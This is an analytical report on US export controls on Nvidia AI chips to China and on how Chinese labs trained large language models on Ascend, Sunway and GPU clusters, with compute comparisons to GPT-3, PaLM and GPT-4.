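Multiplying by the number of bits puts different kinds of arithmetic on one scale. Many chips do twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones. A chip that does 600 trillion 8-bit operations or 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second scores 4,800 either way. If the results differ, the highest one counts. The link speed includes traffic in both directions but excludes the chip's connection to its own memory.

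The A100's peak is 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its score is 312 × 16 = 4,992, which is 4% over the limit. Its links carry exactly 600 GB/s. Nvidia also advertises double the processing speed for matrices in which half the numbers are zero, but the rule excludes that figure.

| Chip | 16-bit teraFLOPS | Score | Links, GB/s | Licence needed under the 2022 test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
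| V100 | 125 | 2,000 | 300 | No |
| A100 | 312 | 4,992 | 600 | Yes |
| A800 | 312 | 4,992 | 400 | No |
| H100 | 989 | about 15,800 | 900 | Yes |
| H800 | 989 | about 15,800 | about 450 | No |
| Ascend 910 | 256 | 4,096 | under 300 | No |

The Ascend 910 is in the table only for comparison. It was below both limits, but the separate Huawei rules had already covered its manufacture for two years. The Sunway processor scores under 900.

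The October rules also restricted parts for any Chinese "supercomputer", which the bureau defined as a system with a peak of at least 100 petaFLOPS in 64-bit arithmetic, or 200 in 32-bit, within 41,600 cubic feet, about the volume of a room 20 metres square and 3 metres high. The definition targeted machines like Tianhe, but a large GPU cluster could also meet it. Nvidia rates the A100 at 19.5 teraFLOPS in 64-bit arithmetic using its matrix units, so 10,000 of them have a combined peak of 195 petaFLOPS.

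Owners of lawfully exported A100s could generally still get replacement parts and software updates without a new licence, but these exceptions did not apply to supercomputers. Fire-Flyer 2 was large enough that it could have met the definition of a supercomputer, depending on the space it occupied, but there is no public sign that the US treated it as one.

### The A800 and H800

Nvidia confirmed on 7 November 2022 that it was selling the A800 in China. Reuters' *Nvidia offers new advanced chip for China that meets US export controls* (2022) found the chip listed on the websites of at least two large Chinese server makers. A distributor's specifications gave its link speed as 400 GB/s. Nvidia said that buyers could not program the chip to exceed the limit. This mattered because the test also covered chips that "are programmable to have" faster links.

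Wayne Lam, an analyst at CCS Insight, told Reuters that the A800's slower links were a clear downgrade for data centres that use thousands of chips together. But the loss was probably small for most training, because the reduced speed applied only to NVLink, which connects chips inside each server. Between servers, the A800 could use the same network cards as the A100.

By a rough calculation, eight A800s would take about 3% longer than eight A100s to process one layer of a GPT-3-sized model. For a sequence of 2,048 tokens, each all-reduce requires every GPU to send about 88 MB, which takes 0.29 milliseconds on A100s and 0.44 on A800s at full link speed. The layer needs six all-reduces if the software recomputes intermediate results, so the A800s take about 0.9 milliseconds longer. At the speed Narayanan and colleagues measured, the A100s take about 27 milliseconds for the whole layer. Real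 links rarely reach their full rated speed, so the true slowdown may be somewhat larger.

For a cluster like Fire-Flyer 2, which at first had no NVLink, the change would have mattered even less.

The H800 lost a larger share of its link speed than the A800 did. A source in the Chinese chip industry told Reuters that its links ran at about half the speed of the H100's. Relative to its arithmetic speed, the H800 had about a quarter of the A100's link speed, so it was more likely to wait for data when engineers split layers across GPUs. But it was more than three times as fast as the A100 in 16-bit arithmetic. For much of 2023, a Chinese company could buy the H800 without a licence but not the slower, older A100.

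Slowing the links between chips was the obvious way to comply with the controls. Nvidia could instead have brought the A100 under the limit by cutting its arithmetic speed by 4%, but the H100 would have needed a cut of about 70%.

### How the October 2023 rule closed the gap

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), announced on 17 October, removed the condition on interconnect bandwidth. A performance score of 4,800 was now enough to require a licence, so the A800 and H800 needed one. The rule also covered the L40S, a data-centre card without NVLink.

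The bureau added a second test to prevent manufacturers from getting around the speed test by dividing one powerful chip into several weaker ones and selling them together. It uses "performance density", which is a chip's score divided by its area in square millimetres. A chip with a score of at least 1,600 needs a licence if its density is 5.92 or more. The law firm Baker McKenzie described the second test as a response to workarounds that used many smaller chips.

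The A100 has an area of 826 square millimetres and a density of about 6.04. Half an A100 would score 2,496, which is under 4,800, but the rule would still cover it because its density would be the same. The rule also set lower limits for less powerful chips that could help train large AI systems, but the V100 remained below all of them.

According to Nvidia (2023), the new rule also required a licence for sales to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, and for sales to many other countries, including Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam. A Chinese company could no longer avoid the rule by ordering through a foreign subsidiary.

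The rule was due to take effect on 17 November, but on 23 October the US government told Nvidia that the rule applied immediately to the company's most powerful data-centre chips, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Informed New Chip Export Controls 'Effective Immediately'* (2023). Nvidia listed the affected chips as the A100, A800, H100, H800 and L40S.

Nvidia disclosed in April 2025 that the US had also begun to require a licence for the H20, a weaker chip the company had made for China (Fortune, 2025). In January 2026 the bureau began to consider licences for the much faster H200 case by case instead of presuming refusal.

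### Which measures applied to each project

| Project | Processors | US measures on the hardware at the time |
|---|---|---|
| PanGu-α (2021) | Ascend 910 | The Huawei rules of 2019 and 2020 |
| CogView (2021) | V100 | None |
| ERNIE 3.0 Titan (2021) | V100 and Ascend 910 | The Huawei rules, for the Ascends only |
| Yuan 1.0 and M6-10T (2021) | GPUs | None |
| BaGuaLu (2021–22) | SW26010-Pro | The Sunway listings of 2019 and 2021 |
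| GLM-130B (May to July 2022) | A100 | None |
| Fire-Flyer 2 (built from 2021) | A100 | None until August 2022 |
| DeepSeek's 2024 models | A100 and H800 | The 2022 and 2023 rules, which did not stop the use of chips already in China |

GLM-130B's training ended less than eight weeks before Nvidia received its letter. If Zhipu had needed to import its A100s that autumn, it would have had to wait for the A800. If part of Fire-Flyer 2's 2022 expansion came after August, High-Flyer must have used GPUs already in China or found another source.

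The controls' effect on Wu Dao 2.0's largest model is the hardest to determine. If a Sunway machine trained it, the listing of the Wuxi centre could hardly have affected it, because the listing had been in force for less than eight weeks when BAAI announced the model. Neither BAAI nor Peng Cheng Laboratory was among the seven organisations listed in April 2021 or the 28 that the bureau singled out in October 2022, but Peng Cheng faced difficulty because its supplier was Huawei.

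### From the date of a rule to a shortage of chips

An export rule stops new deliveries, so it may not affect an existing cluster until years later. High-Flyer's A100s were still training models in 2024, long after Nvidia had to stop selling them to China. Peng Cheng Laboratory's Ascends also kept working after TSMC stopped making them. Controls begin to constrain a company when it wants to expand, replace worn-out chips or move to a faster generation.

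When some companies asked for more notice before future rules took effect, the bureau replied in 2023 that delaying the October 2022 rules by six months would have let Chinese buyers acquire chipmaking equipment and stockpile supercomputer parts. But it left the A800 and H800 unrestricted, which gave buyers of AI chips nearly a year to stock up.

Nvidia also warned investors, in its public report for the quarter that ended in April 2023, that the US could restrict the A800 and H800 at any time. Chinese companies that expected to need GPUs in 2024 therefore had good reason to order them early. When the new rule came, Nvidia had already filled its Chinese orders for 2023 and was trying to deliver some of those for 2024 before mid-November, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Fortune (2023). The US then ordered Nvidia to comply immediately, which cut this effort short.

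Nvidia's revenue fits this timing. China had at times accounted for as much as a quarter of its data-centre sales. Fortune (2024) reported in February that the share had fallen to a mid-single-digit percentage after the October 2023 rule, which came about 14 months after the first letter. Revenue is an imperfect guide, because Nvidia's sales elsewhere were growing so fast that China's share would have fallen anyway. Nvidia had expected little short-term damage, since other customers wanted all the chips it could make.

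### Does DeepSeek's success show that the controls failed?

The dispute became serious in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that came close to the best American ones. R1 was built on DeepSeek-V3, which the company reported training on 2,048 H800s. Some critics took this as proof that the controls had failed. They argued that a Chinese company had nearly caught up using chips that the US considered weak enough to export, and had perhaps become more efficient because it had no better ones.

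Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has long made the related argument that the controls encourage China to develop its own chips and shut American companies out of the market. Nvidia loses sales under the controls, so it has an interest in this view, but the view may still be right. Chinese customers had much less reason to put up with Ascend's immature software while they could buy A100s.

Defenders of the controls reply that DeepSeek got plenty of good chips before the rules applied or through gaps in them. The timing supports much of this. High-Flyer bought its A100s before any restriction existed, and the H800 was sold openly in China until 23 October 2023, five months after High-Flyer named the new company. NSDPI's judgement that press accounts understated DeepSeek's hardware also supports the claim that it had plenty of chips.

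Liang Wenfeng's own account also supports this side. In a second interview with Yu, in July 2024, Liang said that the ban on advanced chips was DeepSeek's problem and that money never had been. This is what one would expect from a company relying on chips bought the year before. A founder may find it convenient to blame a shortage on Washington, but Liang said this half a year before DeepSeek became famous, when there was little to gain from exaggerating.

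High-Flyer was already economising when it built Fire-Flyer 2 in 2021, before the US restricted its GPUs, which weakens the argument that scarcity made DeepSeek efficient. Export controls may have strengthened the habit of economising, especially when engineers had to work around the H800's slower links, but they did not create it.

DeepSeek's success is therefore good evidence against the 2022 chip test, which allowed exports of a GPU three times as fast as the one it was meant to stop. But DeepSeek trained its model in 2024 on H800s from 2023, so we can't tell from it whether Chinese companies would manage without new H800s under the 2023 rule.

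Smuggling could change this assessment. Nvidia could never sell the H100 to China without a licence, so any that DeepSeek had in China would point to a failure of enforcement. The estimate of 50,000 newer GPUs does not establish whether DeepSeek had H100s, because it may combine them with H800s and H20s, which were legal to buy at the time. Nvidia's large sales through Singapore have also attracted suspicion. In August 2025 Nvidia said that US-based customers accounted for 99% of the revenue from controlled data-centre chips billed there.

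## How far did Ascend training get after 2021?

New Ascend processors became scarce after Huawei lost TSMC as its manufacturer, but Huawei kept training models on the ones it had. In March 2023 its researchers presented *PanGu-Σ*, a mixture-of-experts model with 1.085 trillion parameters trained on 512 Ascend 910s for about 100 days. Two years later Huawei trained a dense model on 8,192 newer Ascends at more than half their peak speed. Among its customers, DeepSeek reportedly failed to train a model on Ascends in 2025, but state-owned China Telecom had by then used them to develop several models, the largest with more than a trillion parameters.

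### From PanGu-α to PanGu-Σ

The team started from the weights of the 13-billion-parameter PanGu-α and kept the first 32 of its 40 layers dense. In each of the last eight, it replaced the feed-forward part with 640 experts, as tests on smaller models had shown that experts worked best near the output. Each expert has about 210 million parameters, so the 5,120 experts hold 1.07 trillion, nearly the whole model. Each began as a copy of the part it replaced, so the team did not have to train a trillion parameters on Chinese from scratch. The copies diverged during training because each received different tokens.

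The experts in each layer form 40 groups, one for each domain of text. The four largest domains are Chinese, English, a mixture of the two, and code, with about 75 billion tokens each. The other 36 have about 25 billion tokens in total and include 26 more languages, six programming languages, law and poetry.

PanGu-Σ replaces the learned gate with random routed experts, which need only a table that the team filled in at random before training. The text's domain determines the group of experts, and the token's entry in the table determines the expert within that group. In English text, the token "bank" therefore always goes to the same expert in a given layer, whether the text is about rivers or money. The expert can still process the two meanings differently, because the attention step adds information from the surrounding words to its input.

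This method has no gate to train and keeps each token within its domain's group, which reduces all-to-all communication. It also lets users extract the experts for one domain and run them as a smaller model, such as the team's dialogue model with about 38 billion parameters. The table gives each expert an equal share of the vocabulary, but some tokens are far more common than others, so some experts may still do more work than others.

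### Keeping idle experts in CPU memory

At 16 bytes per parameter, PanGu-Σ needs 17 TB of memory for training, slightly more than 512 Ascend 910s have in total. The team estimated that intermediate results raised the requirement to over 32 TB, which would take more than 1,000 processors. The team therefore moved the optimizer values to the ordinary memory of the 64 servers, which had 750 GB each, and used the servers' CPUs to update the weights.

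Doing this the simple way was too slow because, at every step, a trillion gradients and updated weights had to cross the slow connection between the Ascends and the CPUs, and the CPUs had to process them all. The team instead copied and updated only the experts that the current text needed. In the first stage of training, all the text came from the four large domains, so about 90% of the experts did not need to be copied. Throughput rose 6.3 times, to 69,905 tokens a second. At the old speed, training on the full 329 billion tokens would have taken about 11 months.

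Even so, the Ascends were idle most of the time. Each step covered 524,288 tokens and took 7.5 seconds. Since each token passes through only about 13 billion parameters, 512 Ascends at full speed could have done the arithmetic in 0.3 seconds, so utilisation was about 4%, not counting recomputation. The whole run took about 2.6 × 10^22 FLOP, half as much as the 200B version of PanGu-α and a twelfth as much as GPT-3.

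The run also lasted almost twice as long as the 54 days that the measured speed implies. Failures and restarts probably took up some of the extra time. A full checkpoint of the model was 10 TB, and training failed when all the servers uploaded their parts at once and saturated the network, so the team staggered the uploads.

On the 16 Chinese tasks that PanGu-α's developers had used to test it, PanGu-Σ averaged 64.6 with no examples in the prompt, compared with 60.7 for Baidu's ERNIE 3.0 Titan and 48.6 for the 13-billion-parameter PanGu-α. Its lead over ERNIE came almost entirely from four fill-in-the-blank tasks, and the two models' averages on the other twelve were within half a point of each other. ERNIE is a dense model and does about twenty times as much arithmetic per token, so a near tie is still a good result for PanGu-Σ.

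### The clusters of 2023

Several organisations announced larger Ascend clusters in 2023. Peng Cheng Laboratory planned a bigger machine than Cloud Brain II, which had 4,096 processors. In October, Huawei and iFlytek, a company best known for speech recognition, introduced a cluster called Feixing-1. iFlytek said it used Feixing-1 to train Spark V3.5, a language model it released in January 2024.

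An announcement like this shows how many chips an organisation has or hopes to have, but little about how much training they can do. At PanGu-Σ's 4% utilisation, 10,000 Ascend 910s would do about as much work as 1,000 A100s at the 34% that Narayanan and colleagues achieved. A larger cluster should do better than 4%, because it has enough memory to avoid constantly copying data to and from CPUs. But CodeGeeX, even though it fits easily on a cluster of Ascends, also ran at less than a third of its eventual speed until Tang's group rewrote parts of the software. In 2023 the platform could keep a long job running, but getting good speed from it took expert help.

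### Pangu Ultra

Huawei's Pangu team reported a far bigger run in *Pangu Ultra* (2025), training a dense model with 135 billion parameters on 13.2 trillion tokens. That took about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, 34 times GPT-3's total and roughly 400 times PanGu-Σ's. The team used 8,192 Ascend chips, each with 64 GB of memory and a 200-gigabit link to other servers, both double the Ascend 910's figures.

The team divided the model much as PanGu-α's developers had, with each layer split over the eight processors of a server and the layers split into eight pipeline stages. That allowed 128 copies of the model, but each copy then received only 16 sequences per step, and the pipeline would have been idle 30% of the time. PanGu-α probably had the same problem, but worse. The team reduced the idle time by giving each processor six short runs of layers instead of one long one. Each processor then finishes a run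 and passes on the result sooner, so the others wait less. Idle time fell to 6.8%, and utilisation reached 43%.

Further software changes raised utilisation to more than 52%, not counting recomputed operations. The most important changes sped up the attention step and split matrix multiplications and the communication that follows them into small pieces, so that a processor could send one piece while calculating the next. On the same measure, GLM-130B's developers reached 32.5% on A100s in 2022.

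Training error never spiked, which is notable for a model with 94 layers. The team normalised the output of each part of a layer before adding it to the rest, and made these outputs start smaller in models with more layers. In a test with a 13-billion-parameter model, training error spiked repeatedly with the ordinary design, and the model ended with lower scores.

After further training on reasoning, Pangu Ultra roughly matched DeepSeek's R1, scoring 80.8% on competition mathematics problems against R1's 79.8%. Its scores from before that stage are harder to trust. It got 97% on one school reading test, where models from DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba got between 50% and 57%, but it was well behind all three on another reading test. The last part of its training text included Huawei's own question banks, which may have taught it the format of some tests.

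To train its flagship model in this run, Huawei used Nvidia's Megatron, which researchers with Nvidia GPUs already knew, together with its own extension, MindSpeed. PanGu-α and PanGu-Σ had both used MindSpore.

### Pangu Ultra MoE

An MoE model was harder to train efficiently. *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025) describes one with 718 billion parameters, a little larger than DeepSeek's R1. To fit the model to the hardware, Huawei's team wrote a simulator that predicts how fast a given model will run on Ascends, and used it to compare about 10,000 designs without training them. Ascends can do a lot of arithmetic for each byte they receive, so wide layers suit them. The chosen design, with 61 layers, trained nearly 15% faster in simulation than an otherwise identical one with 66. The simulator predicted that one full step would take 15.5 seconds, and it took 17.2 on the real cluster.

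The team's early setup, on about 4,000 Ascends, reached 18.9% utilisation, about the same as BaGuaLu's on the Sunway. Slow communication between processors, a shortage of memory and uneven loads on the experts kept utilisation low.

The team replaced the single all-to-all with two steps, one between servers and one inside each server, and ran both while the processors computed. To save memory, it recomputed only selected results and moved others to the servers' ordinary memory. It also wrote a program that predicts which experts will be busy and moves them to balance the work. With these changes and about 6,000 Ascends, utilisation rose to 30.0%. Each processor did about 1.6 times as much useful work as before, and the cluster could process a trillion tokens in eight days.

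### DeepSeek's failed attempt

Huawei published both results in the spring of 2025. That August the Financial Times reported that Chinese officials had encouraged DeepSeek to use Ascends, but that the company had tried to train R2, the planned successor to R1, on them and given up. DeepSeek ran into "persistent technical issues", according to the passage quoted in insideHPC's *DeepSeek Model Delay Forces Use of NVIDIA GPUs* (2025). It switched to Nvidia chips for training but kept Ascends for inference (running the finished model for users). The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly delayed its latest AI model after technical issues* adds that the team could not complete a successful training run even with Huawei engineers on site.

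These articles all repeat one report based on three anonymous sources, so they do not confirm one another. If the report is right, the failure it describes is the most informative on record. DeepSeek had some of the best training engineers in China and a strong political reason to succeed, and Huawei's own team had been training a model of nearly the same size and type. Ascend chips could evidently train such a model in 2025, but doing so seems to have required people with long experience of the platform.

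DeepSeek's models have since come closer to being trained on Ascend chips. In June 2026 a team led by Huawei post-trained a DeepSeek model with 1.6 trillion parameters on 1,000 Ascend 910C chips, according to James's *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model* (2026). Post-training teaches a pre-trained model to follow instructions or reason better, and needs much less computation than pre-training. In November TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) cited a Chinese newspaper's report that DeepSeek planned to use Ascends for its next main model. DeepSeek had reportedly planned the same for R2.

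### LongCat-2.0 and Xing 4

As late as 17 June 2026, *Can Chinese silicon replace Nvidia?* (Shen, 2026) stated that nobody was known to have pre-trained any of China's top models on Chinese chips. Thirteen days later, the food-delivery company Meituan released LongCat-2.0, an MoE model with 1.6 trillion parameters that uses about 48 billion of them per token on average. Meituan trained it on more than 30 trillion tokens with a cluster of 50,000 Chinese chips, according to *训练全程由国产芯片完成，美团万亿级参数大模型 LongCat-2.0 发布* (杨, 2026).

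In its launch figures, Meituan describes the chips only as domestic. They were almost certainly Ascends, because the engineers had to handle errors in HCCL, Huawei's communication library. Udinmwen (2026) also attributes the chips to Huawei in *LongCat-2.0 outperformed Gemini 3.1 Pro on several coding benchmarks*.

Once it was running steadily, the cluster processed more than a trillion tokens a day, which took nearly as much arithmetic as GPT-3's entire training. That is only about 67 teraFLOPS for each of its 50,000 chips, roughly a quarter of the peak of the original Ascend 910 from 2019. Newer Ascends are faster, so Meituan's utilisation was probably well below Pangu Ultra's.

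| Model | Ascends | Parameters | Parameters used per token | Training tokens | Training compute, relative to GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PanGu-α, largest version (2021) | 2,048, later 1,024 | 207 billion | 207 billion | about 40 billion | 0.16 |
| PanGu-Σ (2023) | 512 | 1.085 trillion | about 13 billion | 329 billion | 0.08 |
| Pangu Ultra (2025) | 8,192 | 135 billion | 135 billion | 13.2 trillion | 34 |
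| LongCat-2.0 (2026) | 50,000 (probably Ascends) | 1.6 trillion | about 48 billion | over 30 trillion | at least 27 |

LongCat-2.0 has twelve times as many parameters as Pangu Ultra but took about the same computation to train, perhaps slightly less. It is important mainly because an Ascend customer, Meituan, completed a run of this size a year after DeepSeek reportedly could not.

The best technical account of a customer's training run comes from China Telecom, which had already extended its TeleChat models to over a trillion parameters with Ascend and MindSpore in 2025. *TeleChat to Xing4* (2026) describes how the company used MindSpore and 8,192 Ascend 910Cs to pre-train a 285-billion-parameter MoE model that uses 17 billion parameters per token. By then Huawei was selling Ascends in "SuperPoDs", large groups of processors with very fast links between them. China Telecom's engineers used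 these links to eliminate pipeline parallelism. They split the weights across the processors within a SuperPoD and fetched each layer just before using it, so only gradients had to cross the slower links between SuperPoDs. On a test cluster of 1,024 processors, this cut the time per step from 36.4 seconds to 31.8.

A second change cut it to 28.9 seconds. Their optimizer, Muon, needs a whole weight matrix at once, and every processor with a slice of the matrix had been repeating the same calculation. The engineers made one processor do the calculation and send the others their parts of the result.

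Xing4.1-Preview, the model that came out of this work, is competitive with the smaller models of leading Chinese companies. According to *国芯训国模，真交卷了* (云鹏, 2026), it scored 96.2 on one Chinese ranking of AI agents in November 2026, just behind "Flash" models from DeepSeek and Zhipu at 96.6, and came third for coding.

### Why it took so long

A shortage of chips is the simplest explanation for the slow start, but it fits only some of the cases. It fits PanGu-Σ well, since its developers named the number of available accelerators as the main barrier to training such models. With twice as many Ascends, they could have kept the whole model in fast memory, so the shortage slowed training as well as limiting capacity. A shortage does not explain CodeGeeX's poor initial speed. It also does not explain why DeepSeek's run failed, because extra chips do not fix a program that keeps breaking down.

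Immature software explains more. Huawei's team got about a fifth more work out of the same cluster for Pangu Ultra by improving the software, and Meituan's engineers raised their utilisation 1.5 times. Gains that large are possible only when the starting point is poor. Inference provides similar evidence. *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (2026) reports that the Ascend version of vLLM, a popular program for running models, is a separate codebase that reimplements much of the original and still lacks some of its features. Chu (2026) notes in *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code* that, until recently, most such programs were tuned for Nvidia chips and Ascend users had to adapt them at their own expense.

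Unreliable hardware and networks are hard to tell apart from bad software, because both can crash a job. SiliconANGLE (2025) cites analysts who blamed unstable chips and slow links between them, and a Berkeley researcher who considered Huawei's software inferior. Meituan's experience suggests that reliability was a serious problem in its own right. Its engineers cut the daily failure rate by more than 70%. They also wrote operators that always give the same result for the same input, which makes it possible to catch a chip that miscalculates.

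Some faults are hard for a supplier to find unless somebody runs very large jobs on its machines. China Telecom's engineers found that background tasks on a server's CPUs could delay one Ascend processor, which then held up all the others waiting for its data. Reserving CPU cores for training raised throughput by 1–2% on 512 Ascend processors and by 5–10% on 8,192.

These problems matter more than the Ascend's raw speed, although Nvidia is still ahead there. According to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Nvidia's B200 has almost twice the memory bandwidth of the Ascend 910C, and Western chips also have faster links. This makes Ascend training slower and more expensive, but Pangu Ultra's 52% utilisation suggests that good software can make up for much of this disadvantage.

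Customers reasonably responded to these problems by preferring Nvidia, but that made the problems last longer. Until October 2023, a Chinese company could legally buy an H800 and use software that thousands of other teams had debugged, so few had reason to be the first to find the faults in a 10,000-chip Ascend cluster. Meituan began adapting its software to Chinese chips in 2023, when foreign ones were becoming hard to get, according to 王 in *美团开源万亿参数大模型 LongCat-2.0，五万卡国产算力全流程训练*. It released LongCat-2.0 three years later. If Meituan and other large customers had started in 2021, when PanGu-α had already run on 2,048 Ascends, they would probably have found many of these faults well before export controls made Ascend their main alternative.

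## How did Chinese training compute compare with that of leading labs abroad?

The gap was small in late 2021, when Inspur's Yuan 1.0 took about half as much training compute as Gopher, which Google's sister company DeepMind published two months later. It had grown very large by 2023, when OpenAI's GPT-4 took an estimated 26 times as much compute as DeepSeek's 67-billion-parameter model, released eight months after GPT-4. China's known machines were fast enough to have closed much of this gap, but nobody dedicated one of them to training a single language model for long enough.

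### Ten training runs

The table lists the runs in order of publication. "Est." marks outsiders' estimates. The other compute totals are calculated at six operations per active parameter per token.

| Model | Published | Hardware | Parameters used per token | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Relative to GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | V100s, perhaps 10,000 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3.1 × 10^23 | 1 |
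| PanGu-α | April 2021 | 2,048, later 1,024 Ascend 910s | 207 billion | about 40 billion | 5.0 × 10^22 | 0.16 |
| Yuan 1.0 | October 2021 | 2,128 GPUs | 246 billion | 180 billion | 2.7 × 10^23 | 0.84 |
| Gopher | December 2021 | Google TPU v3s | 280 billion | 300 billion | 5.0 × 10^23 | 1.6 |
| ERNIE 3.0 Titan | December 2021 | V100s and up to 1,920 Ascend 910s | 260 billion | 668 billion (est.) | 1.0 × 10^24 (est.) | 3.3 (est.) |
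| PaLM (Google) | April 2022 | 6,144 TPU v4s | 540 billion | 780 billion | 2.5 × 10^24 | 8 |
| GLM-130B | August 2022 | 768 A100s | 130 billion | 400 billion | 3.1 × 10^23 | 1.0 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 25,000 A100s (est.) | unknown | 13 trillion (est.) | 2.1 × 10^25 (est.) | 67 (est.) |
| PanGu-Σ | March 2023 | 512 Ascend 910s | about 13 billion | 329 billion | 2.6 × 10^22 | 0.08 |
| DeepSeek 67B | November 2023 | not published | 67 billion | 2 trillion | 8.0 × 10^23 | 2.6 |

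For PanGu-α and GLM-130B the arithmetic is:

PanGu-α: 6 × 207 billion × 40 billion ≈ 5.0 × 10^22 FLOP

GLM-130B: 6 × 130 billion × 400 billion ≈ 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP

PanGu-α is 18% larger than GPT-3 but took about a sixth of the compute to train. GLM-130B is a quarter smaller than GPT-3 and took almost exactly the same amount of compute. It came a little over two years after GPT-3, and by then Google had trained PaLM with eight times as much.

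PanGu-Σ used less compute than any other model in the table, despite its trillion parameters. Google's GLaM, a mixture-of-experts model of similar size, has seven times as many parameters as GPT-3. According to *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink* (2022), GLaM activates up to 95 billion parameters for each token, about seven times as many as PanGu-Σ.

The GPT-4 figures come from *Compute-intensive models*, a database kept by the research group Epoch AI. OpenAI did not publish the model's size or the length of its training run, and Epoch AI's 90% range for the compute is wide, from 8 × 10^24 to 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP. Even the low end is ten times the training compute of DeepSeek 67B.

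DeepSeek's run was probably not the largest in China that year. Tencent announced in September 2023 that its Hunyuan model had over 100 billion parameters and had trained on more than two trillion tokens, from which Epoch AI estimates 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP of training compute. The estimate for BlueLM, a model from the phone maker vivo with 175 billion parameters and a trillion training tokens, is 1.05 × 10^24 FLOP. Both estimates rely on brief company statements and assume that the models are dense. If both are right, GPT-4 still used about 17 times as much training compute as Hunyuan.

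### Why published totals disagree

Wu and colleagues reported that training Yuan 1.0 took 4,095 petaFLOPS-days, which is higher than the total in the table and more than GPT-3's 3,640. (One petaFLOPS-day is a day of computing at 10^15 operations a second, or 8.64 × 10^19 operations.) But they counted eight operations per parameter per token, including the recomputed forward pass, while GPT-3's total is based on six. If six are counted for both models, Yuan 1.0 took 3,072 petaFLOPS-days, 16% less than GPT-3.

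Wu and colleagues also listed PanGu-α at 796 petaFLOPS-days, again counting eight operations per parameter per token. That implies about 42 billion training tokens, close to the usual figure of 40 billion. They compared the models' final training error too, and Yuan's was the lowest of the three. This is weak evidence of quality, because the models were trained on different text, in different languages, and split it into tokens differently.

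ERNIE 3.0 Titan has the least certain compute total. Baidu did not publish the number of training tokens, so Epoch AI assumed one pass through the company's 4 TB of text, or 668 billion tokens at 167 million per gigabyte. At PanGu-α's ratio of about 235 million per gigabyte, one pass would be around 940 billion tokens. But Sun and colleagues wrote in December 2021 that the model was "still in training" and that all their test results came from an insufficiently trained version. Training on 668 billion tokens with 1,920 Ascends would take about 75 days at GLM-130B's utilisation or eight months at 10%, so the published version had probably seen much less text than Epoch AI assumed.

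Epoch AI nonetheless rates this estimate "Confident", which Epoch AI defines as accurate within a factor of three. That seems generous.

Ding and Xiao gave two much lower figures for the same run. Their table lists 4.2 × 10^22 FLOP, a twenty-fifth of Epoch AI's estimate, but their text gives 3,634 petaFLOPS-days, or about 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP. The second figure is based on a calculation by Baidu's researchers that training GPT-3 on 2,048 V100s at half their peak speed would take 28 days, which Ding and Xiao mistook for ERNIE's training time.

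They also listed GLM-130B at 4.6 × 10^22 FLOP, a seventh of the figure above, because they counted 96 GPUs instead of 96 servers with eight GPUs each. Multiplying by eight gives 3.7 × 10^23, which is somewhat high because the cluster did not do useful work for the whole two months.

### What the machines could have done

The number of days a machine needs for a training run is

training compute ÷ (peak speed × utilisation × 86,400 seconds).

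The result depends heavily on utilisation. *The Feasibility of Training Sovereign Language Models in the Global South* (2025), which applies the same formula to possible projects in Brazil and Mexico, assumes 55.2%. No Chinese team reported a figure that high between 2020 and 2023. The table below shows how many days each machine would need for a run the size of GPT-3's, using three lower values from actual runs: about 4% for PanGu-Σ, 19% for BaGuaLu and 32.5% for GLM-130B.

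| Machine | Peak 16-bit speed | Days at 4% | Days at 19% | Days at 32.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud Brain II (4,096 Ascend 910s) | 1.05 exaFLOPS | 87 | 18 | 11 |
| Sunway (96,000 nodes) | 5.3 exaFLOPS | 17 | 3.6 | 2.1 |
| Fire-Flyer 2 (10,000 A100s) | 3.1 exaFLOPS | 29 | 6 | 3.6 |

All three machines could have finished such a run within three months, even at the lowest utilisation. The right-hand column is most realistic for Fire-Flyer 2, which had Nvidia GPUs and reached 42% on a much smaller model. The only measured value for the Sunway machine is 19%, from a mixture-of-experts model. A dense model might have run more slowly there because engineers would have had to split its layers across many slow processors.

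These machines were also large by foreign standards. If OpenAI had 10,000 V100s for GPT-3, they had a combined peak of 1.25 exaFLOPS, only a fifth more than Cloud Brain II. Google's 6,144 TPUs for PaLM had a peak of about 1.7 exaFLOPS, little more than half that of Fire-Flyer 2. But OpenAI had an estimated 25,000 A100s for GPT-4, two and a half times as many as High-Flyer owned. At the utilisation achieved in training GLM-130B, Fire-Flyer 2 could have trained PaLM in a month and GPT-4 in about eight months.

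At 32.5% utilisation, the GPU-hours High-Flyer's cluster logged in 2022 come to about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, the same as the estimate for GPT-4's training compute. However, High-Flyer's total was divided among more than a million separate tasks.

### Why the usable capacity was lower

Few owners could give a whole machine to one model. The PanGu-α team moved half its processors to other experiments midway through the 200B run. Epoch AI found that even MiniMax and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu), which work only on AI, used most of their research and development compute for experiments rather than final training runs. It compared the spending they disclosed before their stock-market listings with estimates for the models they had published.

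Hardware failures also delayed training. At Baidu, errors on the connections inside servers caused sudden drops in communication speed, and some GPUs had memory errors that the hardware could not correct. Baidu's engineers changed its PaddlePaddle framework to replace faulty machines automatically. This requires spare servers, which count toward a cluster's theoretical peak speed but normally do no training.

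Software could waste almost half of a machine's speed. According to Sun and colleagues, Ascends were fast at plain 16-bit arithmetic but slow with small matrices and inputs of varying size, both of which are common in language models. They also took longer than GPUs to start each small operation. As a result, the processors running ERNIE's two smaller networks held up the rest of the pipeline. After Baidu's software divided the layers differently to account for this, training ran 2.17 times as fast on 1,920 Ascends as it had on 1,568, with each processor doing about 77% more work in the same time.

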